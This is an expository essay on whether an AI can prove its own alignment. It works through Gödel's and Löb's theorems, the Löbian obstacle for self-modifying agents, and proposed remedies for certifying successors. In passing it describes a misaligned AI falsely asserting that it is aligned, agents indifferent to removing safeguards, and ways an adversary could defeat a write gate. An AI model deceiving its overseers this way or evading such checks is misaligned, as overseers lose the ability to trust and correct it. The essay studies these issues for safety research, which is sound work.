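# Can a safe AI verify its own alignment? Self-proof, outside certification and testing

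## The question and the logic it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as its designers or users intend. Verifying alignment is the further problem of establishing that a particular system does behave that way, preferably before it can do harm. The most demanding way to verify ordinary software is mathematical proof, which raises the question of whether an AI that is good at mathematics could prove its own alignment.

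Suppose an AI system reports, "I have proved that I am aligned." The report's value depends on what the system proved, which axioms it used, and whether anyone else can check the proof. Some writers hold that logic alone makes the report nearly worthless. Citing theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955, they argue that a reasoning system cannot establish that its own reasoning is reliable, so a certifier working in a stronger formal system must do it. Others reply that a small checking program outside the AI is enough, or that testing and monitoring can replace proof.

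Self-verification here means that a system establishes by its own reasoning that it has a stated safety property. An external certifier is a person, program or body, separate from the system, that establishes or checks the claim that the system is safe. Self-verification and external certification both need a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour that counts as safe, because "aligned" is not a mathematical term and nobody can derive it from axioms. At best, then, an AI can prove that it meets the specification, which leaves open whether the specification is the right one.

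### Formal systems, checkers and strength

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements, called theorems, from them. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether a given text is a proof. A program that does this, by checking each line in turn, is called a proof checker. It does not have to find the proof, which may be very hard.

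The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction (if a statement holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number). ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Arithmetic matters to software because one can encode programs, their states and their inputs as numbers, so a claim about what a program will ever do becomes a claim about numbers.

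A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system fails completely because it proves every statement. A system is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still have false theorems. People also call a proof checker sound if it accepts only valid proofs. This is a different property, because such a checker will accept valid proofs of false statements if the axioms are false.

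Here, one system is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and also proves that the other is consistent. Strength depends on a system's axioms and rules, not on the intelligence or computing power of whoever uses it. A faster machine running PA proves the same theorems sooner. A mathematician of ordinary ability who accepts ZFC is working in a stronger system than a superhuman prover that keeps to PA. Adding the single axiom "PA is consistent" to PA also makes a stronger system, and a proof checker for it would run on an old laptop.

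### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

To ask whether a system T can prove its own consistency, we first have to express that consistency in the language of T. Gödel did this by numbering the formulas and the proofs. "This text is a proof of that formula" then becomes a computable relation between two numbers, and "T proves P", written Prov(P), becomes the arithmetical statement that some number stands in that relation to the number of P. Consistency, written Con(T), means that T does not prove an absurdity such as 0 = 1, so it can be expressed as not-Prov(0 = 1).

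By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

What "a certain amount" has to deliver is a provability statement that behaves properly. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* list the three conditions, which go back to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and which Löb simplified. For all statements A and B:

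- if T proves A, then T proves Prov(A);
- T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B);
- T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

PA meets all of them, though showing that it meets the last takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

Löb's theorem concerns the reflection principle for T, which looks even more modest than the claim that T is consistent. The principle is the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", or Prov(P) → P. It is a schema, with one instance for each P, because no single sentence of T can express that all the theorems of T are true. This follows from Alfred Tarski's result that T has no formula expressing truth for all the statements of its own language. Anyone who thinks T is sound will accept every instance, but T does not prove them all.

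Gödel had built a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable", and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that amounts to "I am provable" is provable. Löb showed that it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, and his reason is general. If T meets the three conditions, then for every statement P, T proves Prov(P) → P if and only if T proves P. So the instances of reflection that T can prove are exactly the redundant ones, where T can prove P itself.

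The proof is short enough to follow. Suppose that T proves Prov(P) → P.

1. By Gödel's technique of self-reference there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", that is, to Prov(S) → P.
2. T therefore proves S → (Prov(S) → P). Carrying this inside the provability statement, by the first two conditions, T proves that if Prov(S), and if also Prov(Prov(S)), then Prov(P).
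3. By the last condition Prov(S) already brings Prov(Prov(S)) with it. So T proves Prov(S) → Prov(P).
4. T proves Prov(P) → P by assumption. Chaining the two, T proves Prov(S) → P.
5. But that is what S is equivalent to, so T proves S, and hence, by the first condition, Prov(S).
6. From Prov(S) and Prov(S) → P, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the false statement 0 = 1. Suppose T proves its own consistency, not-Prov(0 = 1). A false statement implies anything, so T also proves Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. This is an instance of reflection, so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Any T that meets the conditions and proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

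These theorems do not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which is complete and decidable. Dan Willard has also built weak systems that lack multiplication as a function and prove their own consistency. The wording of the consistency statement matters too. J. Barkley Rosser devised a provability statement that counts a proof only if no proof of the negation comes earlier in the numbering. A system can prove itself "consistent" in that sense because the definition already rules out contradictions. The theorems also do not make consistency unknowable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, they concern what can be derived within one system, and for many systems mathematicians have good consistency proofs that use means from outside the system. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936.

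Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, uses a simple case to show how the missing reflection principle limits a machine in practice. A machine M reasons in a system S and may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant signals that it has proved A. M cannot act on the signal. It can conclude that A is provable in S, but the step from there to A is an instance of the reflection principle. M therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and go through it line by line to prove A for itself, even though the outcome is not in doubt.

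The obvious fix is to let M act when it proves "A is provable in S" as well as when it proves A. Weaver grants that this works in the case of the assistant. But M may prove "either A, or A is provable in S" without proving either half, and then neither permission applies, although one of them clearly should.

### Rice's theorem

Writing on alignment often cites Rice's theorem, a result about programs, alongside these results about axioms. Henry Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A property of programs is semantic if it concerns what a program does, such as halting on every input, rather than how its text looks, such as containing an if-then-else statement. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. He showed that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Never taking a forbidden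 action is such a property on any sensible definition of "forbidden".

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but it implies nothing about any single program. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that prints one word and stops never overwrites a file. Without contradicting the theorem, programmers can write a program so that the proof is easy, and they can use a verification tool that sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects safe programs.

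The published proofs that alignment is unverifiable depend on a distinction that is easy to miss, between a general verification procedure and the verification of a particular system or property. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws it correctly. Computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying alignment under open-ended conditions of use, but they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. The blog essay *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* is more sweeping in tone, but its thesis is that no sufficiently expressive AI can have a total internal procedure that correctly certifies all nontrivial properties of itself. An AI that certifies the one property in its specification would therefore not be a counterexample.

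Rice's theorem also does not support the case for an outside certifier, because a certifying program faces the same limit as the AI. A stronger formal system does not remove that limit, since a program that searches through the system's theorems is also an algorithm.

### The argument for outside certification

With Löb's theorem in hand, the argument that an AI needs a certifier in a stronger system goes like this:

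1. The AI reasons in a formal system T and acts on what T proves.
2. To trust its own proofs of safety in general, including those that it has not found yet or will never inspect, the AI needs the reflection principle for T, at least for statements of the form "this is safe".
3. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T cannot supply the principle, because it proves only the redundant instances.
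4. A stronger system can supply it.
5. Therefore an external certifier, reasoning in the stronger system, has to certify the AI.

An online research note, *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, gives a short version of the argument: a theorem prover cannot certify its own correctness with the principles it embodies, certification takes a stronger system, and the stronger system cannot certify itself either. Almost every part of this argument is open to dispute, though the disputes are of quite different kinds.

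The assumption in step 1 fits a theorem prover and the idealised agents that logicians study, but it does not obviously fit the AI systems now in use. The same research note objects that a large language model is not a first-order theory, that its "consistency" has no formal definition, and that Gödel's theorem does not directly apply to it. Such a model can write one proof in PA and another in ZFC, and most of what it does is not proof at all. If there is no T, there is no reflection principle for T to lack. This does not make the model trustworthy, but any reasons for distrust must come from something other than Löb's theorem.

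Step 2 depends on the words "in general". Weaver's machine doesn't need reflection when it can read the whole proof, and neither does anyone else who receives the proof. Reflection is needed when a proof is too long to read or doesn't exist yet, as when an agent that rewrites itself has to approve a successor whose reasoning it cannot read in advance. I think this need has not been shown for an AI that must submit a proof before each risky action.

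For an AI that must hand over each proof before each risky action, nobody has shown that it arises.

Löb's theorem makes step 3 the firmest of the five, but Artemov (2026) disputes it in *Provability of Consistency*. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but rejects the usual reading of it. Hilbert took consistency to mean that no finite derivation ends in a contradiction, which is a claim about each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula Con(PA) quantifies over "all x", and PA has unintended interpretations in which "all x" includes infinite numbers that code no real derivation. Artemov concludes that the formula is stronger than Hilbert's statement. He replaces it with an infinite list of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. What he calls a selector proof of such a list consists of a computable function that produces a PA proof of the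 n-th item for each n, and a PA proof that the function always succeeds. Artemov constructs one and thinks it removes the supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI.

Artemov shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still proves none of the instances of Prov(P) → P that Löb's theorem rules out, and step 3 as worded survives. His paper bears more on step 2. For any particular text t, PA does prove a weaker principle, "if t is a proof of P, then P". Whether t is a proof of P can be settled by calculation. If it is, PA proves P, and if it is not, PA proves that it is not, so the conditional follows either way. A system can therefore rely on any proof it has in hand, but it cannot infer P merely from the statement that a proof of P exists.

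Step 4 is correct, but the short version omits a qualification. A system that proves T consistent does not automatically prove every instance of reflection for T. It does prove the instances where P is universal, meaning that P has the form "this event happens at no step". If T proved a false statement of that form, T could also verify a counterexample and would therefore contradict itself. Many safety properties have this form, so a consistency proof is enough for them. Proving reflection for arbitrary P takes stronger axioms, and for PA the axioms of ZFC are sufficient. Even so, step 4 offers little reassurance, because anyone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt a system that contains all of T and more. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* leaves this point to its readers as an exercise. Anyone who doubts the stronger system would then need an even stronger one to certify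 it.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 4 to step 5, because a stronger system need not be an outside one. An AI that has been working in T can adopt the axiom Con(T) and, in the resulting stronger system, prove that its old proofs of universal safety statements were right. It cannot do the same for the new system, but no certifier can do that for its own system either. An outside body can also be useful without a stronger system, since it may work in T, or in something far weaker, and check the AI's proofs one at a time. Logic gives a reason to want more axioms. Any reason to want a separate certifier has to do with honesty and error, which the theorems do not cover.

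### A check on every write

A small example shows how much an AI could prove about itself without involving any of this. Suppose an AI consists of a planner, which can be arbitrarily large and inscrutable, and a gate a few lines long. The planner cannot write to disk, so it sends write requests to the gate. The gate compares the target of each request with the name of a certain file F, rejects the request if they match, and otherwise carries out the write. The claim to prove is "this program never overwrites file F".

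The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step, the program has written nothing. Suppose that it has not overwritten F after n steps. At the next step, it either writes nothing, which leaves F untouched, or makes a write that passed through the gate and so has a target other than F. Hence the program never overwrites F. The proof allows the planner to make arbitrary requests, so it holds even if the planner has false beliefs, reasons in an inconsistent system, or is trying to destroy F. The proof needs only weak arithmetic. Rice's theorem does not prevent it, because the question concerns a single program that its designers built to make the answer provable.

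Such a proof can go wrong in its assumptions. It depends on every write passing through the gate, the planner being unable to alter the gate, F having no second name that the comparison misses, and the hardware behaving as modeled. An able adversary would target these conditions. They are engineering conditions, and a stronger formal system would not make any of them more likely to hold.

The AI could find this proof itself, and it would then have verified itself in the sense defined above. So it is false, as a general statement, that an AI cannot prove itself safe. Logicians have met the same confusion about proof checkers. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) warns against the "mistaken view" that one cannot verify a proof checker in its own logic. Whether the checker's code correctly implements the rules is an ordinary question about a program,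 and Gödel's theorems are irrelevant to it. They apply only to the question of whether the rules themselves are consistent.

Compare the claim "everything I prove safe is safe". Let Safe(x) mean that program x never overwrites F, and suppose that the AI's system T proves, for every program x, that Prov(Safe(x)) implies Safe(x). Let B be a program whose only instruction is to overwrite F. T proves Prov(Safe(B)) → Safe(B) as one instance of the general claim, so by Löb's theorem T proves Safe(B). But T can also prove that B is not safe by tracing its single step, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T that contains enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove the general claim, even for a property as simple as never overwriting one file, and even if every program that T proves safe is in fact safe.

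The first claim concerns a program and a file, while the second concerns all the proofs that T will ever yield. A designer needs the second kind of claim if the AI is to approve new programs without anyone looking at the proofs.

### What a self-issued certificate would be worth

Even if Gödel had been wrong and a consistent system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone who doubted the system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so the proof would not show whether the system was consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes this point and argues that Gödel's theorem matters mainly for a different reason. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker, less controversial system can prove ZFC consistent either, and Hilbert had hoped for a proof of that kind.

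A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom gives a consistent system. The new system nevertheless proves its own inconsistency.

Artemov replies to the objection about broken systems that the evidence for consistency is an ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail if the system were inconsistent. He says that formalising the argument inside the system serves only to certify that it uses no outside assumption, and that the result is a single finite object that an independent checker can verify. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it means that the case for consistency depends on the mathematical argument and on somebody's judgement of it. The formal object alone would not be enough, as an argument that Weaver gives for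 a different purpose shows. For any number g, if g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation shows this. If g does code one, the system proves everything, including that g does not. So for every g the system proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. This reasoning yields a function of the kind that Artemov asks for, and it works equally well for an inconsistent system.

AI raises a second difficulty, unrelated to logic. The sentence "I am aligned" is evidence of alignment only to the extent that an aligned AI is more likely to produce it than a misaligned one. A misaligned AI that gains from being believed also has a strong reason to say it, and to say it fluently. If the AI adds that it has proved its alignment, that does not help a listener who never sees the proof. Greater ability does not help either, because it makes an honest report more likely to be correct but a dishonest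 one harder to detect.

If the report comes with a proof, the proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it or why. The listener needs a specification worth having, axioms that the listener already accepts, and a sound checker that the AI has not tampered with. Then even a hostile author can supply a good certificate for a claim like the one about file F, and the listener can ignore everything the author says about itself. If the AI instead reports that a proof exists but is too long to write out, the listener is in the position of Weaver's machine and needs a reason to believe that whatever T proves is true. A stronger system can supply that reason if the listener accepts its axioms.

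## An agent that must prove its successor safe

An AI that builds its own replacement has to rely on proofs that nobody has written yet. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modeled this situation mathematically in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. In the most direct version of the model, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle because it comes from Löb's theorem.

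### Why the agent refuses

The first agent, A1, reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G. It takes an action only if T proves that taking the action achieves G. One possible action is to switch on a second agent, A2, and leave the work to it. A2 follows the same rule with the same T, but it may be much faster or better at finding proofs. Before switching it on, A1 has to prove that doing so achieves G, and the attempt goes like this:

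1. A1 can read A2's program, so T proves that A2 takes an action b only if T proves "if A2 does b, then G".
2. T also proves that A2, once switched on, will take some action.
3. T therefore proves that if A1 switches A2 on, there is an action b such that A2 does b, and T proves "if A2 does b, then G".
4. To get from there to G, A1 must pass from "T proves that if A2 does b, then G" to "if A2 does b, then G". This is the reflection principle for T.
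5. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of that principle only if T already proves "if A2 does b, then G" without it. A1 would have to work out the consequences of b for itself.

The assumption in step 2 may not hold, because A2 might search forever and do nothing. Weaver suggests two ways to secure it. A slow method of reaching G may already be known to work, so that A2 only has to look for a faster one, or the designers may accept an exhaustive search that finds nothing.

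Working out every possible b in advance would defeat the purpose of building A2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that A1 be able to trust A2 without doing this, and called the requirement the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that a theory of trust between agents must allow for the first agent being unable to predict what the second will do. A1 has to base its trust on general facts about how A2 makes decisions.

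The file F from the earlier example shows how odd the refusal is. Suppose the goal is that nobody ever overwrites F, and A2 carries out every action for which it finds the required proof. A2 will overwrite F only if T proves that F survives. A consistent T never proves this, for the same reason that it cannot prove the file-overwriting program B safe. So A2 is safe if T is consistent. But T cannot prove its own consistency, and if T were inconsistent, A2 would eventually find a "proof" that allowed it to overwrite F. A1 therefore has to reject A2, even though A2 could be unsafe only if T were inconsistent, a fault that A1 would share.

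Reasoning about the future one step at a time does not help either. Even if A1 has proved that, for every n, T proves "F is intact at step n", it cannot infer that F is intact at every step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a T that always allows this inference, and Weaver showed that no consistent system containing PA does. The inference would turn the earlier argument about g into a proof of the system's own consistency.

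Weaver's simplest remedy is to let A2 think but not act. A2 then becomes a theorem-proving assistant, and A1 can read its proofs or use one of the devices described below. For an AI that rewrites itself, he suggests that this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may change. The drawback is that A1 must stay involved in every action, which may be slow, though many people worried about AI safety would gladly accept that.

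### Five generations down

The argument fails if A1 reasons in a stronger system than A2. Let T0 be PA, and let each system from T1 to T5 be the previous one plus every instance of the reflection principle for that previous system. An agent that acts on proofs in T5 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T4, because T5 contains the reflection principle for T4, which step 4 of the argument requires. That successor can approve one that uses T3, and so on down to T0. The agent that uses T0 cannot approve a successor this way. An agent that starts at T5 therefore gets five generations of successors, each logically weaker than its predecessor.

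The later agents may still be faster and more knowledgeable, and they would prove the same things as the first on most engineering questions. But with each generation, the line of agents loses some of its ability to approve further generations.

The designers can allow more generations by starting higher. Starting at T1000 gives a thousand generations, which could be enough for a company that plans a few dozen upgrades. The designers can also combine all the systems T0, T1, T2 and so on into one, usually written Tω, which proves every one of them sound. An agent that uses Tω can pick a successor at any numbered level, but once it has picked one, the number of generations left is finite. Mathematicians can continue the hierarchy past Tω, but every descending sequence of systems in it still ends.

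In this model, a certifier must be logically stronger than the agent it certifies, whereas an agent that improves itself aims to build successors at least as strong as itself. Logical strength falls from one agent to the next only when each newly approved agent becomes the certifier of its successor. A certifying component that uses T1 and is never rewritten can approve any number of agents at T0. The model therefore gives designers a reason to keep a certifier that is stronger than the agents it approves and that those agents do not replace. That certifier could be a regulator or a locked part of the AI, so the model does not specifically favor outside certification. The drawback in either case is that the certifier cannot approve an improved replacement for itself.

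### The button that nobody presses

According to Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. He calls both constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavour, and thinks the nonstandard flavour is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

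One construction uses a bottomless chain of systems, each of which trusts the one below it. This endless trust has its own danger, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to have a certain button pressed at some time, no matter when. On the first day, A1 can press the button or leave it to A2. A1 reasons that A2 will act only if A2 has proved that its action gets the button pressed, and that A2's proofs are reliable, so leaving it to A2 achieves the goal. A2 reasons the same way about A3, and A3 about A4. The button is never pressed, even though every agent has a proof that it will be.

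All the proofs in this story reach a false conclusion, but no agent can catch the error on any given day, because nothing that has happened so far refutes "someone will press it later." An infinite chain therefore has to restrict what its agents may conclude from each other's proofs, or they can justify putting the task off forever. The paradox affects goals of getting something done more than prohibitions, since an agent that keeps putting off its work leaves file F alone.

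A simple version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, shows how it can avoid the paradox. All the agents use the same system, whose language includes a constant κ that stands for a natural number no axiom specifies. The system replaces the reflection principle with a weaker axiom: if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

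This axiom doesn't let the system prove anything false. When κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. When κ is 8, it means only that all the system's theorems for κ = 7 are true. If they are, the axiom is true, and so are all the theorems for κ = 8. The same step works for every number, so by induction the theorems are true whatever number κ is.

The designers must now restate the goal in terms of κ. Each agent may act only if the system proves that its action keeps F intact for the next κ steps. A1 is considering whether to switch on A2. Switching it on takes one step and does not affect F. A2 will then act only if the system proves that its action keeps F intact for κ steps from that point. By the weaker axiom, A1 can conclude that F will stay intact for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the step used to switch on A2 gives the required κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A1 can therefore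 approve A2, A2 can approve A3 by the same argument, and no agent uses a weaker system than the one before.

The same rule gives the right answer in the button case. The goal becomes "someone presses the button within κ steps", which means now if κ = 0. A1 cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable and has to press the button itself.

Each agent certifies its successor for only κ steps, and no agent can extend that guarantee to all future steps. A mathematician working in a stronger system can carry out the induction above, see that the theorems hold for every value of κ, and conclude that F is never overwritten. The stronger system thus proves something the agents cannot, but it does so once for the whole design, so the mathematician does not have to inspect each generation. Later researchers adapted the idea to a working theorem prover.

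### Licence to act without the truth

Weaver's own 2013 proposal changes what an agent needs to know before it may act. He adds a symbol to the language for "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. An axiom scheme he calls capture allows the step from any statement A to "A is assertible". He leaves out the reverse step, from "A is assertible" to A, because it would assume that all justifications are sound, including those that rely on that step. He also gives up the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. If either principle were restored, a sentence that amounts to "I am not assertible" would cause trouble, much as the liar's "this sentence is false" does.

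A further axiom makes all the main axioms of the system assertible. The system then proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. This does not contradict Gödel, because the system does not prove that it is consistent. Weaver therefore adds a rule that if A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. His machine can now use the assistant that reports having proved A, since the machine can infer "A is assertible" from "A is provable". The rule also handles the awkward case of "either A, or A is provable".

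The trust is now in the permission rule instead of the axioms, and the designers have to supply it. Whether they should depends on whether the underlying arithmetic is sound. Weaver proves that if it is, no false arithmetical statement is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the extended system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent with that system would be permitted to do anything that a proof of 0 = 1 licenses. Designers who adopt the rule are therefore assuming that the arithmetic is sound, which the machine cannot check for them.

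Assertibility alone is also not enough for a successor that may act. A1's argument about A2 yields "it is assertible that G is assertible" where A2 had only "G is assertible", so each agent's conclusion has one more layer of assertibility than its successor's. Weaver therefore requires A1 to prove G with κ1 layers, A2 with κ2 layers, and so on, where κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on without end. No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, since a decreasing sequence of natural numbers has to stop. But any finite set of the equations can be satisfied, so they do not produce a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number, and he admits that the device is nonstandard. It also breaks his own permission rule unless one complicates it further.

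Another way out is to weaken the logic until it can no longer be used to derive Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. He finds that the standard ones become contradictory once they allow self-referential sentences, because they combine two assumptions. The first is that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it, which corresponds to the last of the three conditions on provability, the step from Prov(A) to Prov(Prov(A)). The second is that knowledge is always true, or that beliefs are consistent.

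Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop the first assumption. In both, knowledge still implies truth, so the agent keeps a reflection principle for whatever it knows. But it can know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. He considers this realistic for people, who have incomplete evidence about themselves.

Ahrenbach's logics describe A1 poorly. The condition they drop holds for provability in PA and in any formal system that contains PA, so designers cannot drop it. The logics show that a thinker with limited self-knowledge can consistently hold that its knowledge is true, but not how an agent that acts on formal proofs could approve a successor after reading its source code. Neither logic proves that the agent believes its own beliefs are true, and trusting a successor's beliefs would require something like that.

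### Trusting a successor by degrees

Perhaps an agent should not demand certainty that its successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and his co-authors note that he did not prove such agents can trust their successors. Also in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz constructed a way to assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities.

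The main idea is to allow a tiny margin of error in the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities. The sentence Q, which means "the probability of Q is below one half", shows why this is needed. If the probability were below one half and the agent were certain of this, it would have to be certain of Q, which would make the probability one. If the probability were one half or more and the agent were certain of that, it would have to reject Q, which would make the probability zero. Both cases are contradictory. The construction avoids this by setting the probability at exactly one half and leaving the agent unsure whether it is below one half. Whenever the probability of a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does, so it knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

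The proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give a procedure that a computer could follow to calculate it. Demski and colleagues say that a theory of trust built on such an assignment would therefore remain somewhat unrealistic.

*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does give a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them each day with more computing time. No bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited gains at limited risk by betting against these probabilities. The procedure also comes to rely on its own later probabilities. Conditional on its probability for a statement being above 90 per cent on a certain later day, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the agent uses a high degree of belief instead of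 the proof that A1 needed.

These guarantees hold in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that takes. Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything, because the procedure has not yet had time to do much computation. An agent that must decide now whether to switch on a successor therefore gets no definite assurance from them. The result also covers only beliefs, so a successor could have excellent beliefs and use them for a goal that A1 would abhor.

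*Understanding Trust* deals with actions. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The paper applies this definition to a single agent at different moments, to determine when the agent at one moment would leave its later decisions alone. It assumes the agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

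In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all situations at once. If its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes only a few lines, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward effects as some policy without it. The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

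The other version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, someone offers an agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets 10 dollars for choosing green twice, 5 dollars for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one too. It would do better to rewrite itself, so the theorem needs an assumption that excludes such cases.

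The strongest theorem in the paper needs five assumptions. The agent must know that it will decide by the rule it now uses, but it need not know what it will decide, which satisfies the Vingean principle. Each self-modification may change only the agent's response to one situation and may not trigger further self-modification. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be, or overestimate it, before it knows which action that is. The paper compares this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it, and concedes that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The paper calls its proofs sketches and describes even the improved results its authors hope for as "woefully unrealistic".

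Two limits matter more for safety than the lack of realism. First, the theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it may still be indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it. Second, the agent judges its future decisions by its own goals, so an agent with terrible goals satisfies the theorem as easily as one with good goals. The paper's hoped-for extension to alignment would put a human in the place of the first agent and ask when the human would have no reason to wish the AI different. That would require an argument about the human's values and knowledge, which the present theorems do not contain.

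### Does any of this bind a real AI?

Nobody builds AI systems that act only when they can prove that an action achieves a goal. The announcement of the 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work and that first-order logic describes most real environments badly. It also says that the draft doesn't settle how agents that reason with probabilities should decide on self-modification. Nor does it settle how agents with limited computing power should choose actions, since they cannot find the best one and "good enough" is too weak a standard.

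The announcement defends the work by analogy with chess. Anyone who could not describe a program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game, even though such a program is no use in a tournament. One commenter saw no reason to prefer the draft's model of a self-improving AI to a dozen others. He wrote that such an AI could resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions, and he thought it better to wait until people could see what advanced AI looked like. The reply was that research on a hard question has to begin with some formalisation, if only so that people can say exactly what is wrong with it.

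The commenter's objection was right as a prediction about design, since language models came to dominate the field and they do not work by proving theorems. But the underlying question also applies to agents that neither prove theorems nor rewrite their source code. Another commenter observed that a sophisticated agent should be able to look at itself and conclude that it will change its beliefs as evidence comes in and make better decisions as a result. Any agent that plans ahead needs a view like this of its future self. Löb's theorem rules out one basis for that view, a general proof within the agent's own system.

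The more direct reply is that risk accumulates. Suppose that each self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. After a thousand modifications, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 37 per cent. If the chance per modification is one in a million, the total risk over the thousand is about 0.1 per cent, but showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is that low takes roughly three million independent trials without a failure. The announcement therefore argues that statistical tests are unsuitable for changes that could corrupt an AI's goals. Proofs add no such risk at each step if their axioms are true, so the thousandth is as reliable as the first. The argument applies only to the early stages of self-modification, and only to changes inside a computer chip, which behaves predictably enough for proofs about it to be meaningful.

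This argument for proof is reasonable, given its premises. However, failures may not be independent, and none of the proofs will catch a mistake in the specification. More importantly, the argument does not reintroduce the Löbian obstacle if a fixed checker verifies each of the thousand proofs.

Recent work on self-improvement still accepts the obstacle but has mostly given up on exact proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the obstacle to rule out fully certifying a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited horizon. That conclusion is too strong, because a particular successor can still have its own proof, like the program with the gate in front of file F. The limited horizon resembles the κ steps of parametric polymorphism. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that adopt a modification only after verifying it, and treats improvement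 as a relation between the old agent and the new one. It shows that an agent's true score can drift downward even if the agent never modifies its goals, because the proxy differs from the objective it stands in for. A stronger formal system would not prevent this, because the fault lies in what the agent set out to verify.

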